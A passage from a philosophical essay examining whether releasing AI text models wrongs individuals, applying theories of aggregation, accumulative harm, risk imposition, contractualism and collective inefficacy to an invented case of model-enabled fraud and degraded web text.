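In the second row, all three views favour the release, because the users gain more both individually and in total. In the third, each user gains four minutes overall and each of the other 80 million people loses two. If we never add claims together, we compare one user's four minutes with one other person's two and allow the release, even though it wastes 1.3 million more hours than it saves. Partial aggregation does better here, because a loss of two minutes is serious enough to count against a gain of four. We can therefore add up the claims, and the larger total loss rules out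 the release.

The last row has the same total loss as the second, but all of it falls on reviewers, editors and moderators. Each of them loses most of a working week, so someone who never adds claims together would now oppose the release. The invented average of two minutes could easily hide losses like these. STOC's reviewers have presumably lost far more time to AI-written papers than most people have, and under Raz's test a reviewer who loses a week has a much better case for a right than a reader who loses two minutes.

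Rüger's examples are about choosing whom to help, whereas a release causes some of the losses. Many rights theorists think causing a loss is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Even so, a reader's two-minute loss would have to count about 150 times as much to match one user's gain in the second row. Adding up the losses over many years doesn't strengthen the readers' claims much either. At ten minutes a year from all five models, a reader loses ten hours in sixty years, but the time users save also adds up.

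The middle view also has its own problem, which Rüger credits to Patrick Tomlin. It isn't clear which claim the others must be close to. Suppose a fraud victim joins the readers in objecting to the release in the third row. If every claim must be close to the strongest one on either side, the victim's loss makes the readers' minutes irrelevant. But the readers' claims surely shouldn't stop counting because someone worse off has joined their side. If each claim must be close only to the strongest claim against it, the minutes still count.

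Rüger proposes a simpler rule. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, we should help that person. Otherwise, we should do whatever has the best overall result. This rule also gives no weight to the readers' minutes when someone's savings are at stake.

### Accumulative harm and public rules

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg, the source of the cabin example, used the term "accumulative harms" for harms that build up from many small contributions. His main example was air pollution. The exhaust from one car does no noticeable damage, but with enough cars the air becomes dangerous. If every car were allowed because each one is harmless, the air would become poisonous, but banning them all would cause too much hardship.

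Feinberg proposed that a legislature decide how much pollution to allow in total and who may produce it, considering how useful each activity is and how much it pollutes. Someone who breaks these rules acts wrongfully, even if their own exhaust makes no noticeable difference. Without such rules, it is often impossible to say which of the many contributions is wrongful. This matters for rights because Feinberg defined a harm, in the sense relevant to law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and Smuha uses the same definition for AI. Under this definition, the rules help determine whether a setback is a harm at all.

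A legislature could make a similar rule for text models, such as requiring developers to limit bulk accounts or make their models' output easier to identify. A reader could then complain that a company had broken a rule meant to protect people like her. She wouldn't have to show that two minutes outweigh the company's interests, because the legislature would already have weighed one against the other. But the rule would not automatically give her a claim-right, because the company might owe a duty to obey it only to the state.

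The comparison with pollution is weaker for setting a limit. Scientists can measure how much of a pollutant makes people ill, but nobody knows what share of AI text leaves readers worse off, or whether the damage rises steadily or jumps at some point. A limit on the quantity of text would also be crude, because a careless page about drug doses can do much more damage than a careless recipe.

Feinberg's account also seems to imply that a company does nothing wrong by adding to the problem before there is a rule. That may be fair to a company that could not have known what its rivals would do. It is much less convincing when a company knows what is happening and lobbies against any rule. Perhaps companies already have a duty not to obstruct a fair scheme, but that duty would need its own justification.

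### Harm to society and to the means of knowing

Smuha gives several reasons why rights are poorly suited to dealing with harm to society. The harm may appear long after people start using an AI system, and it often comes from widespread use rather than one incident. Many parties may contribute to it, from the makers of the system's components to the networks of organisations that use the system. Often no single human right corresponds to the damage.

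Smuha's answer is to borrow from environmental law. Developers would publish assessments of their systems' effects on society, a public agency would monitor those effects, and members of the public would have rights to information and to a say in public decisions about AI. Nobody would have to show that they had suffered harm themselves. (Environmental law also relaxes the rules on who may go to court.)

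These procedural rights solve the problem of who holds the right. Anyone can hold a right to see a document, and the authority that has the document owes the duty. But these rights don't entitle a reader to a reliable web, and they mostly apply to public bodies rather than to companies that release models.

Marmor's point about the party also applies to what Smuha calls harm to society, because an equal or well-informed society is presumably good for the people who live in it. If so, harm to society may still be harm to individuals, because it sets back interests they can only satisfy together. A rights theorist could then accept most of what Smuha says without treating society as a separate victim.

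Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, argues that AI gradually damages the human rights framework. The phrase "slow violence" comes from work on environmental justice. Teo describes three levels of damage: people become less able to understand what AI systems do to them or to hold anyone accountable, the justifications for particular rights fail, and even broad ideas of human dignity don't cover the new problems.

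The second level matters most for shared information. Raz, following Thomas Scanlon, notes that freedom of speech protects listeners and third parties as well as speakers. If machine-written text made most public speech useless to listeners, part of the case for protecting speech would weaken, even if nobody had silenced any speakers. This loss is still only a prediction, and it would be hard to describe as a violation of one person's right.

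Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, describe a different harm to the means of knowing, in which the majority's way of knowing becomes the default and every other way a deviation. Most models learn from an internet dominated by English and by Western assumptions. Training compresses this material into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Abiri and Towfigh argue that later training to make a model safe or fair changes its outputs but not this foundation.

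Abiri and Towfigh argue that three areas of law miss this harm:

- **Discrimination law** looks for a practice that puts a group at a disadvantage, such as a diploma requirement. In a language model, there may be no single criterion for a court to remove.
- **Cultural, linguistic and religious rights** give minorities space to run their own institutions. A religious school that uses an AI-assisted curriculum may bring the majority's assumptions into that space itself.
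- **Rules on diverse media** help different views to reach the public. They assume that those views have already developed somewhere else.

Abiri and Towfigh cite a benchmark as evidence of unequal performance. The best models scored 80.7% on it in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. This shows that the models serve Yoruba speakers less well, but not that they change how Yoruba speakers think. The claim that training makes the majority's default irreversible also seems too strong, because Abiri and Towfigh themselves describe ways to train models on material from particular communities and to make them represent a wider range of values.

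Yoruba speakers are much better candidates for a group right than the readers of the whole web. They share a language and have a strong interest in being able to use it. Following Marmor, we might say that such a group has a right to the material conditions that let its culture survive, but not a right to have other people value it. Abiri and Towfigh don't make this argument, but want the law to regulate how companies build models, which a legislature could do without first deciding whether anyone's rights are at stake.

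### A right to sound conditions for knowledge

A rights theorist can reply that readers have much more at stake than lost minutes if AI text threatens their ability to find out what is true and to take part in democracy. Everyone needs these abilities, and few interests are weightier.

This reply has some support. In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (2025), Teo draws on the philosopher Carol Gould, who argues that freedom to act means little without the social and material conditions that make action possible. Teo worries that AI systems now shape some of those conditions, including those in which people form beliefs. Marmor, who generally opposes rights to common goods, accepts a right to a fair share of some goods that already exist. On this view, citizens of a democracy have a right to an equal share of political power, even though nobody has a right to political power as such.

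A right to a fair share of reliable information would at least have clear holders. If good reporting moved behind paywalls while junk filled the free web, people who couldn't pay would each have a complaint more serious than the loss of two minutes. Similarly, if officials stopped reading letters because most came from machines, a citizen who wrote her own letter would lose a way of being heard.

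But nobody has yet shown that AI text has taken these abilities away from anyone, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI text and false claims. The reply therefore describes a risk more than an established violation of rights.

Showing that the interest is weighty isn't enough to establish a right either. Preda argues that many proposed rights are really goals, because their proponents never show who has a duty to do what. Raz is less strict, and says we can know that children have a right to education before we know whether parents or the community must provide it. But we have a good idea of what providing an education involves, while it is much less clear what a company has to do, or stop doing, to respect a right to sound conditions for knowledge.

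No single company could fulfill a duty to keep the web reliable. A company could fulfill a duty not to release the model, but that would take a useful tool away from 20 million people and, with four rivals still in business, leave the web nearly as it was. A duty to take reasonable precautions is more promising. A company that hosts its model could keep records that help identify its output and close the accounts of customers who fill the web with junk. These are specific actions, and most of them would burden users only slightly. If the company published the model's weights, it could do much less.

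Raz's fourth step is a problem even for this duty. A reader may have a very strong interest in sound conditions for knowledge, but one company's precautions will rarely make a significant difference to those conditions. The most plausible version of the right therefore needs extra support, which could come from Morauta's suggestion that other people's interests help to justify each person's right, or from a public rule of the kind Feinberg described.

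The duty might also conflict with the right to publish. People use text models to write letters, advertisements and political arguments, and a company that restricts its model restricts some of that speech. Both rights rest partly on the interests of listeners, who benefit from hearing many speakers and from being able to tell which of them to believe. A government that claimed to protect the public's knowledge by suppressing unreliable text could easily damage that knowledge.

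On Raz's account, the right to publish has limits. Someone can have a right to free speech without having a right to libel people, because the interest in reputation may defeat the interest in speaking. Raz also suggests that political, commercial and artistic speech may have separate justifications. If so, a dissident who uses a model to translate a pamphlet could have much stronger protection than the owner of a network of advertising sites about eggs. But neither has libelled anyone, and people have never lost the right to publish just because their writing was dull or careless.

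Precautions differ in how much speech they put at risk. Closing an account that posts thousands of junk articles affects one customer, who can still publish by other means. Labelling every text a model helped write would affect millions of people, including those who used it only to correct their grammar in a second language. If readers learned to dismiss labelled texts, these writers would lose readers because of a problem they had done very little to cause.

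## Small chances of serious harm: is imposing a risk a violation?

In the invented case, about twenty people a year lose their savings to frauds committed partly with the help of one company's text model, but on release day nobody can say who they will be. If the company wrongs anyone that day, it is by exposing them to a 1 in 5 million risk.

Suppose we each have a right that nobody impose any risk of harm on us. A neighbour who makes toast then acts against that right, because the toaster might start a fire, and everyone who drives past our house acts against it too. If the right can never be overridden, nearly everything people do is wrong, which the philosopher Sune Holm calls the paralysis problem. If we instead have only a right not to be harmed, the company could release a model that it expects to ruin twenty strangers, and it would wrong nobody until the harm occurred. Robert Nozick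 saw in 1974 that this was a serious problem for theories of natural rights, and philosophers have since proposed several solutions.

### Risks that never lead to harm

In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Nobody is harmed, but the man seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state could punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would excuse what he did.

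It is less clear what this right protects. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) sets out Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose a workplace toxin makes a quarter of the men who breathe it ill. Each man either has the physical traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them, so the 25% describes the group, not anything that has happened to him. Perry still thinks that exposing the men can infringe their rights, because people have an interest in their health and a further interest in its being secure. John Oberdiek instead appeals to autonomy, arguing that someone at risk has fewer safe options, and so less control over their life, even if they never come to harm.

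Both accounts explain what is wrong with burying landmines along a footpath, whether or not anyone steps on one. They explain much less about a risk of 1 in 5 million. If fraud made it unsafe to answer any message from a bank, people would lose an option they rely on, but one release barely changes how safe it is to answer. Making toast also slightly reduces a neighbour's security, so we still need to know which risks the right rules out. Steigleder says that people have a right not to be exposed by others to serious risks without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. That seems correct, but whether imposing a particular risk violates a right then depends on what counts as a sufficient reason and where the limits are.

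### A limit on the size of the risk

Judith Jarvis Thomson considered and rejected one obvious repair, which is to say that we have a right only against high risks. An example in McCarthy (1997), *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, shows one reason to reject it. A man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. Tipping it into a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, while tipping it into a river would expose a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each. If 1 in 100,000 counts as high and 1 in a million doesn't, only using the pond infringes anybody's rights, even though using the river has a roughly 63% chance of killing someone.

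A limit of this kind rewards spreading a risk thinly, as a company does when it releases a model to the public. If the same twenty victims all came from a town of 20,000, each resident would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and could complain. Lowering the limit enough to cover the release would also cover a Sunday drive that gives someone living by the road a 1-in-a-million risk of death.

Some very small risks also seem to infringe rights. Smith imagines someone who picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires at another person. The risk is 1 in 600,000, but it would be outrageous to do this for fun. Nozick suggested that ordinary risky activities differ because they are useful and a normal part of life. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that shooting at strangers would be little better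 if a society treasured the custom.

### A right against every risk

McCarthy keeps the right against every risk and gives up the idea that rights are absolute. Toast, driving and the release would all infringe people's rights, but an infringement is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the right-holder. The burden of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability. On the earlier assumption that losing one's savings is as bad as losing 20,000 hours, the fraud risk from the release burdens each person as much as the certain loss of

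20,000 hours ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.004 hours, or about 14 seconds.

McCarthy allows many people's rights to combine into a stronger constraint. But even 100 million of these burdens add up to only 400,000 hours, while the model saves its users 100 million hours. The release would therefore infringe everyone's rights, but probably without violating them.

Critics say that this view trivializes rights. They find it odd that a neighbour would infringe your rights by making toast, and odder still that wanting toast would be enough to justify the infringement. McCarthy suspects that this reaction is left over from the belief that rights are absolute, and adds that people may not take small risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough.

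McCarthy argues that shooting is worse than driving, even when the risk is the same, because the shooter intends to impose a risk and the driver only foresees one. A company that releases a model would be in the driver's position, since it doesn't want anyone to commit fraud. Smith responds with an example in which somebody offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. The man only wants the toast, but if he accepts, he is hardly better than someone who fires for fun. Similarly, good intentions don't excuse a company if it accepts a serious risk to other people for very little benefit.

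An infringement can create a debt even when it is permissible, as with the child's medicine on the porch. McCarthy describes two ways to pay it: the company could pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk, or promise full compensation to anyone who is harmed. If twenty people a year each lose $50,000 to fraud, the company could send one cent to each of 100 million people or $50,000 to each victim. Either way, it pays $1 million a year. McCarthy thinks paying the victims is usually better, because it takes far fewer payments and nobody has to work out the probability. But it requires knowing who harmed whom, which nobody knows in the invented case.

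Holm objects that a duty to compensate brings the paralysis problem back. This could happen if people may take risks only when they can guarantee full compensation. Most people then wouldn't be allowed to drive, because they couldn't pay for a serious injury. Insurance solves part of this problem, but it can't compensate someone who is killed.

### Whether the harm would be abnormal

Smith goes back to a limit on risk but measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be. On this account, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation. If the one loaded revolver in 100,000 killed somebody, we would think the victim terribly unlucky, but the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a neighbour's toast burned your house down, you would want to know what had gone wrong, such as faulty wiring or an unattended kitchen. Smith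 concludes that we have a right that others not act in ways that could harm us unless the harm would be sufficiently abnormal.

This also helps with the river. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to swallow a harmful dose, then it would be normal for at least one particular person to do so. If everyone uses the water in the same way, it would be normal for each of them, and the polluter infringes a million people's rights. Spreading the poison among more people lowers each person's probability of harm without making that harm any less normal.

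Smith does not discuss AI, but under the proposal, safeguards could determine whether releasing a model infringes rights at all. If a model will write a scam message for anyone who asks, a victim's loss hardly needs a special explanation, so the release infringes the rights of everyone the fraudsters might reach. If the model has strong safeguards, we would want to know how the fraudster got round them, just as we would want to know how someone got past a high fence to drink from the river. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, so they would matter less in that case.

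A company could reply that every fraud needs a criminal, and that this alone makes the harm abnormal. Smith tentatively links abnormality to responsibility: if harm can occur only because of some independent factor, the person who created the risk isn't fully responsible for it. In the fence example, trespassing counts as abnormal even if there is a 64% chance that somebody will trespass and be harmed. This is a weakness in the proposal, because a safeguard could make each fraud abnormal, and the company would then infringe nobody's rights even if twenty people a year still lost their savings. Smith says that anyone who can't accept such results should look beyond individual rights for an explanation.

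### Complaints before and after the harm

Contractualists approach the same problem by comparing complaints. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so nobody can add up other people's burdens. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. A successful complaint functions much like a claim-right, because it belongs to a particular person whom the act would wrong.

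Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's complaints against a risky act. On the ex ante view, they assess complaints beforehand and discount each possible harm by its probability. On the ex post view, they consider what will foreseeably happen, and anyone who will be harmed has a complaint based on the full harm, even though nobody yet knows who that will be.

Ex ante, each person's complaint about fraud is worth 14 seconds. Even with the two minutes that everyone loses to poor text, it is far weaker than the complaint of a user who would lose five hours if the company held the model back. Ex post, about twenty people will lose their savings. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody will is about 1 in 500 million. Each victim has a complaint worth 20,000 hours.

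| View | Strongest complaint against the release | Strongest complaint against holding back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | About 2 minutes 14 seconds | About 5 hours | Release |
| Ex post, without compensation | 20,000 hours | About 5 hours | Hold back |
| Ex post, with full compensation for fraud victims | 2 minutes | About 5 hours | Release |

The facts are the same in the first two rows, and the strongest complaint decides the verdict in both, so the verdicts differ only because we assess the complaints at different times. They would differ in the same way if we counted only the company's marginal effect, which is two expected victims a year and half an hour saved per user.

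The ex post view would also forbid much that seems permissible. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of air travel. Sooner or later, debris from a plane will badly injure somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint will be stronger than any passenger's. Results like this have led several contractualists, including Johann Frick, to prefer the ex ante view.

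### Frick's defence of the ex ante view

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. With a risky vaccine, each child would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise be unharmed, so about a thousand would die. On the ex post view we should choose the safe vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg.

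Frick asks what we would choose for one child if we thought only of her. Suppose a life in full health scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine gives her an expected score of 9.99 and the safe one gives her 8. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each child's parents that we did what was best for that child, given what we knew. Frick also asks why an unlucky child's complaint should be stronger because other children faced the same risk.

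This argument works for the company's users, who each exchange two minutes and a tiny risk for five hours, but not for the 80 million other people, because the release makes each of them slightly worse off. To justify the release to them, Frick would have to say that their complaints are weaker than the users'.

The ex ante view can also seem to allow terrible things. Almost everyone might expect to benefit from a rule that let doctors pick a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Frick answers by breaking the procedure into stages, as Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Each voluntary act must be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. The experiments fail this test because at some stage the doctors must force a particular, unwilling person to take part. The risky vaccine passes because after the injections only chance decides who dies.

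A company that hosts its model has to justify its conduct at many such stages. Suppose its staff learn that a customer is using the model to defraud the residents of one care home. They can no longer tell those residents that the risk to each is only 1 in 5 million, so they can't justify keeping the account open. A company that has published the weights has no account to close, so the release may be the only stage it has to justify. It would be strange if giving up control made the test easier to pass. Frick could reply that the company must also justify giving up control, since it knows in advance that it won't be able to intervene later.

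### Victims nobody can identify yet

Rüger objects that the ex ante view covertly adds up harms to different people. In the example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at one box with thin glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently scar each hostage. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because no scar is nearly as bad as death.

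Suppose that the boxes are opaque, and any hostage might be in the thin one. Rüger scores a life with the scars at 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain fires at the thin box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the thin box.

This verdict depends on how many hostages there are. With twenty instead of 26, the same calculation would favour saving the person in the thin box, although death and the scars would be just as bad. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", since the numbers matter only by changing each person's prospects. But contractualists wanted to stop a large number of minor injuries from outweighing a life, and here they do outweigh it once there are enough hostages. The release raises the same worry. If its twenty victims came from a billion people instead of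 100 million, each person's complaint about fraud would shrink from 14 seconds to 1.4, though twenty people would still lose their savings.

On the ex ante view, a lot also depends on what the company knows. The invented risk is the same for everyone, but real fraudsters look for easy targets. Suppose all twenty victims were going to come from a group of 50,000 recently widowed people. Each of them would face a risk of 1 in 2,500, which is as bad as losing eight hours. That is more than any user gains, so the company should hold the model back. But it wouldn't know this if it never looked into who was vulnerable. Frick allows us to act in ignorance when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect us to spend, but ignorance would be a poor excuse if a cheap study could have identified the group.

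Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, instead distinguishes risks by whether a particular person is certain to be harmed. Suppose a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is certain to die, so Steuwer gives them a full complaint. If a roulette wheel were going to determine the victim by chance, nobody would be certain to die, and we should discount everyone's complaint. Fraud is mostly like the wheel, since on the day of the release fraudsters haven't yet decided whom to contact. But someone so isolated or confused that they are bound to believe the first convincing message is more like the person with the predisposition.

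### Complaining about both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they had to live with. A child who dies from the virus after getting the risky vaccine can object to her death and to having faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of it. A child who gets the safe vaccine can object to the paralysed leg and to a policy that made it certain. If the second child's two objections together are stronger than the first child's, we should choose the risky vaccine even on the ex post view.

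Whether they are stronger depends on how much weight we give to risks. Suikkanen allows for versions of the view with different weights, and argues that some of them will give the right answers. This makes the view hard to refute, but also hard to apply to a new case. A user who had to go without the model could object to losing five hours and to living under a principle that was certain to deprive people of useful tools. To outweigh a fraud victim's loss of 20,000 hours, the objection to the principle would have to be thousands of times as strong as the objection to the lost hours. That is hard to believe about one text model, but easier to believe about a general rule against every useful technology that will ruin a few people, and contractualists do test general principles rather than single decisions.

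### Adding up small risks

Partial aggregation adds up only claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim against them. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that neither its ex ante nor its ex post version works for risks. Suppose we can save either Ted or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will select from eight million. Ex ante, each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, which is too small a claim to count against Ted's certain death. The ex ante version therefore requires us to save Ted and let 800 people die.

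The objection to the ex post version starts with Bill, who faces a 1-in-100-million risk of death. We can either remove his risk or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger, and obviously we may prevent the broken fingers. If 99 million people face the same risk as Bill in a single lottery, one of them will almost certainly die, and on the ex post view the broken fingers no longer count. But nobody's risk has increased, so it is hard to see whose claim has become stronger.

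Francis proposes that a small risk of death should count as serious when we decide whether to include it in the total, but as small when we decide whether it excludes other people's lesser claims. When we add up the claims, we discount the death by its probability. On this view, we should save the 800 New Yorkers and may prevent the broken fingers.

The release would also be permissible. Users have no claim against it, because each expects to gain overall. The fraud risk to the other 80 million people adds up to 320,000 hours. With the two minutes each of them loses, the total is about 3 million hours, while the users gain almost 100 million.

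Francis compares this kind of result with our attitude to in-flight entertainment. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, but it is far from obvious that manufacturers must stop. This is some evidence that we treat unidentified deaths differently from the death of a known person, but weaker evidence that we are right to, since few passengers have thought about where the pollution goes.

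### Whether contractualism collapses into cost-benefit analysis

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that contractualists have failed to find a real alternative to adding up costs and benefits. On the ex post view, someone could reasonably reject almost any principle that allows people to take risks. On the ex ante view, each person will prefer the principle that gives them the best prospects. If risks and benefits fall evenly, that will usually be the principle with the greatest net benefit overall, so contractualists will reach the same conclusions as cost-benefit analysis.

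This is a fair description of the vaccine example, where every child faces the same odds. It fits the release less well, because only 20 million people get the benefits. An ex ante contractualist would also allow the earlier model that saves each user only six minutes, even though that model fails a cost-benefit test. So the two methods do differ, although in this case the difference counts against contractualism. Fried accepts that the methods can diverge when risks fall unevenly, but thinks such cases are exceptions, at least for bodily harm, because we rarely know enough about who is at greater risk.

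Frick answers worries about numbers by making contractualism only one part of morality. Suppose we can either rescue a trapped miner or use the money to cut a hundred other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, although making the mine safer would save two lives on average. If there were a thousand other miners, it would save twenty, and Frick thinks the effect on people's overall well-being would then justify leaving the trapped miner to die. Rüger and Francis both doubt that contractualism adds much if we need other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply contractualism to widely released AI, where the numbers are always large.

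Fried deliberately sets compensation aside, but contractualists may have more to say about compensation than about totals. A payment from the company to a fraud victim makes a large difference to the victim, even though it leaves the total much as it was.

### People who bear the risk without the benefit

About sixteen of the twenty expected victims don't use the company's model. Users at least chose it, and they gain from it on average. Francis notes that people who stand to gain from a risky activity might withdraw any complaint about its risks, which would leave only non-users to object.

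Non-users have a stronger complaint than users because nothing offsets it, but on the ex ante view it still amounts to only 2 minutes 14 seconds. It may be smaller still if firms that use the model charge them lower prices. Their lack of consent doesn't give them a veto either. McCarthy holds that people should normally seek consent before infringing a right, but not when this would be unduly onerous, and no company can ask 80 million people for consent.

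Endörfer asks what we owe people in this position if we go ahead. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and falling debris costs him an arm. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could pay Jeb that amount after the accident, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and give Jeb nothing more. To someone who is indifferent to risk, the two schemes are worth the same beforehand. On the ex ante view, nobody could reasonably reject the 50 cents, a conclusion Endörfer considers callous.

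Defenders of the ex ante view might say that people dislike risk, or are afraid of ending up like Jeb. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance could make up for that, and Jeb would still get nothing after the accident. Defenders might also say that we have a duty to help injured strangers. If that duty stops at driving Jeb to hospital, he remains much worse off than he needs to be. If it extends to paying him $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

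On the ex post view, Jeb can reasonably reject air travel unless he gets something close to full compensation. By the same reasoning, the release is permissible if and only if the company compensates fraud victims. At $50,000 per victim, full compensation would cost five cents a year per user, so the company would have little basis for objecting to the expense.

Compensation does not make everything permissible. Endörfer rejects a principle that would let people shoot strangers in the leg as long as they paid for the injuries, because some conduct is objectionable whatever its consequences. And no one can compensate a person who dies, so if the model's medical advice would foreseeably kill somebody, releasing it would again be wrong on the ex post view, unless withholding it would lead to even more deaths.

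Jeb can point to the debris in his field, but victims of untraceable fraud have no particular company to ask for payment. The five companies could pay into a fund for everyone who loses their savings to AI-written fraud. The fund would need $5 million a year for 100 victims. Without it, the companies have no way to pay the people they owe. On the ex post view, that is a reason against releasing the models, because the releases are permissible only if the victims are paid.

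## Small contributions: does one release make a difference?

If critics ask a company to pay into a fund for fraud victims, it might reply that its own model made almost no difference. This reply combines the excuse that the company's contribution was too small to matter with the excuse that a rival would have made the same contribution anyway.

The first excuse is an instance of the inefficacy problem. If many similar acts together cause harm, but no single act seems to make a difference, it is hard to explain why any one of them is wrong.

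### Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case called the Harmless Torturers. As Nefsky describes it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine whose dial has a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. One notch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but a thousand notches together cause excruciating pain. Any torturer can truthfully say that the victim would have suffered just as much without their turn of the dial.

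Another of Parfit's cases, Drops of Water, concerns help instead of harm. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Any water the donors pour into a cart will go to the men in equal shares. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, or about a drop, which is too little to relieve anyone's thirst. So each donor seems to have no reason to give, although the pints together would end the men's suffering.

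Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. An act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong, he argued, if it is one of a group of acts that together cause harm. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him instantly. Neither assassin's shot changed whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

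Nefsky objects that Parfit doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer could say that adding one notch made no difference to the pain and so was not among the acts that caused it. Parfit proposed further principles to settle this, but later admitted that they excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

The companies that have released text models are easy to list, but it is harder to say which other acts belong in the same set. Fraudsters also rely on email services, stolen address lists and banks that make transfers quickly. A wide enough set would include many people who have done nothing wrong.

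### Small chances of a large effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to solve the problem without appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold should therefore expect a purchase to add

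1/25 × 25 birds = 1 bird.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of a purchase. With crates of 100 instead of 25, a purchase would be a quarter as likely to trigger an order, but the order would be four times as large.

Kagan then corrects a detail. A purchase changes the butcher's order only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and it doesn't matter who buys the 25th or 50th bird. If the shop sells 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of the buyers had stayed at home. If it sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 buyers could have prevented the second order. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting an order of 25 birds, so the expected effect is still one bird.

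This quantity is the expected difference, which is the sum of the possible differences, each multiplied by its probability. Nye and colleagues point out that people who don't judge acts purely by their consequences can use it too. Anyone who thinks we have a reason not to harm others can accept that we also have a reason not to risk harming them.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that shoppers often know more than Kagan assumes. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts to have an expected effect of one shirt. But given Richard's sales record, its chance of taking sales past 18,000 is far smaller, so its expected effect is close to zero.

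Budolfson thinks many supply chains have buffers like Richard's unsold shirts. Supermarkets, for example, sell some of their expired meat to dog food makers. Even a small buffer can absorb the effect of one purchase if it is reliable.

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) answer with an estimate from agricultural economics. If Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects, so the average effect must be about 0.76 of a chicken. Some purchases may have much less effect, but then others must have more. Shoppers should expect their own purchase to have roughly the average effect unless they have a reason to think it is unusually ineffective.

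Both sides could be right about different markets. Budolfson shows that we can't work out the expected difference from the average alone, and Isaacs and colleagues show that buffers don't make everyone's purchases ineffective. A shopper rarely knows enough to tell whether a purchase is an exception. But a large AI company has only a few rivals and watches them closely, so it may know a good deal about what would happen if it held back a release.

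### Harms without a trigger

Kagan's arithmetic works only if there is a trigger. He argues that the torturers' dial must have one, though it doesn't seem to. If we ask the victim after every notch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer has to change at some notch, so he must feel a difference there.

Nefsky isn't convinced by the argument, which resembles the sorites paradox. In that paradox, adding one grain of sand never turns something into a heap, although enough grains clearly make one. Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that, according to Nefsky, everyone has to solve this paradox, and we can't use it to prove that a sharp trigger exists. Perhaps the victim's pain gets worse over many notches without getting worse at any one of them.

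Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, makes this easier to believe by comparing pain with colour. Two patches of nearly the same shade can look identical, and so can the second patch and a third, even though the first and third look different. Similarly, each setting on the dial could feel the same as the next while settings further apart feel different. Spiekermann sets out four claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

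1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on what that act changes, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
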